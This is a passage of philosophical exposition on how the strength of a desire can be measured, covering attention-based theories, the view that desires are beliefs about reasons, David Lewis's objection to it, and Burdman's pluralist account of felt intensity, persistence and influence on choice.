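Some theories of desire don't give feelings this role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that someone who wants tea will tend to make some, enjoy the thought of it, judge it a good idea and keep thinking about it. Each of these effects is the basis for a theory of desire and a way to measure a desire's strength. The most widely held theory, like Heathwood's behavioural sense of "want", measures strength by what the person would do. This measure compares one person's desires with each other, so it doesn't distinguish Bob from Bob*.

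*On Strength of Desires* (2026) instead identifies a desire's strength with its power to influence attention. It rejects a pleasure-based theory because "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately. It also argues that reflexes, conditioned responses and habits can move us without desire, because only goal-directed action involves desire. And a strong desire can have no effect on action because the person believes that nothing will satisfy it, represses it or can't act.

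Attention theories also have to distinguish attraction from aversion. An evening run may occupy Bob's and Bob*'s attention equally, even if Bob can't stop thinking about how to escape it and Bob* can't stop looking forward to it. In T. M. Scanlon's version, someone who desires a thing keeps thinking about it in a favourable light, with their attention drawn to apparent reasons for having it. This distinguishes the two men if Bob* sees much in favour of running and Bob sees it only as less bad than the alternatives. It is hard to imagine this difference without imagining that Bob* finds the prospect pleasant and Bob doesn't.

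The encyclopedia entry also objects that attention theories focus too narrowly on reasons. Someone who wants her football team to win will notice news about the game and people discussing it, even when neither is a reason to want the team to win.

### Strength as belief about value

How strongly we want something may depend on what we believe about it. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that wanting to do something is the same as believing one has a reason to do it. Reasons vary in strength, so the strength of a desire could be the strength of the reason the person believes they have.

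Feelings are less important on the theory that desiring something is believing one has a reason to pursue it. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without believing that she has a reason to eat, and the theory implies that she then has no desire to eat. It also implies that a smoker who believes she has a strong reason to quit wants to quit, even if she can't motivate herself to do it. The climate campaigner's feelings wouldn't make it hard to say how much she cares, because her desires would be as strong as she believes her reasons are. A Vulcan could also have strong desires without feeling any emotion.

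But Williams thinks that basing desire on belief about value brings back many of the problems with appealing to reasonable desires. If Bob and Bob* have the same evidence about what is good, the same beliefs are reasonable for both, and so are the same desires. A defender could answer that Bob* knows he enjoys running and takes his enjoyment as a reason. His feelings would then make his desire stronger, but only through his beliefs about them.

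David Lewis raised a more technical objection to the idea that a rational person desires something to the degree that she believes it is good. Suppose that Mara's desire to travel always equals her confidence that travelling is good. In the standard theory, becoming certain that she will travel doesn't change how desirable she finds travelling, so it can't change her confidence that travelling is good. Now suppose she learns only that she will travel or travelling is good, or both. This makes her more confident that travelling is good. If she then learns that she will travel, her confidence falls back to where it began. The desirability of travelling hasn't changed at any point, so her desire and her belief can't have matched throughout. Some philosophers have responded by restating the connection between desire and belief, while others doubt that decision theory captures the relevant notions.

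Animals are another difficulty. Rats seem to want to escape from cats, but it is doubtful that they have beliefs about what is good. Burdman also cites Michael Stocker's example of a depressed man who thinks he deserves nothing good and wants bad things to happen to him.

### More than one kind of strength

Burdman concludes that no single measure captures the strength of a desire. A psychiatrist may feel her attraction to a patient more intensely than her desire to do the right thing, even though the desire to do the right thing is stronger. Felt intensity also changes with expectations. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon, but this needn't mean that they want cigarettes more.

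He also measures a desire's strength by how long it lasts and how often it returns. People with addictions rarely rate their individual cravings near the top of the scale, and they can often resist each one. Their desire may be strong mainly because the cravings keep coming back. A professional athlete's desire to win can be strong because it lasts through years of strict training and setbacks, even if she seldom feels it intensely.

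Burdman holds that none of these measures is more fundamental than the others, and that which to use depends on our purpose. Theo's desire to travel can then be ten times as strong as Iris's when measured by how it feels, but no stronger when measured by how it affects their choices. To predict whether Iris will keep saving for a trip, we should look at how long her desire lasts and what she would give up to travel. If Heathwood is right about welfare, a charity deciding which of them to send on a trip should look at how attractive each finds it.
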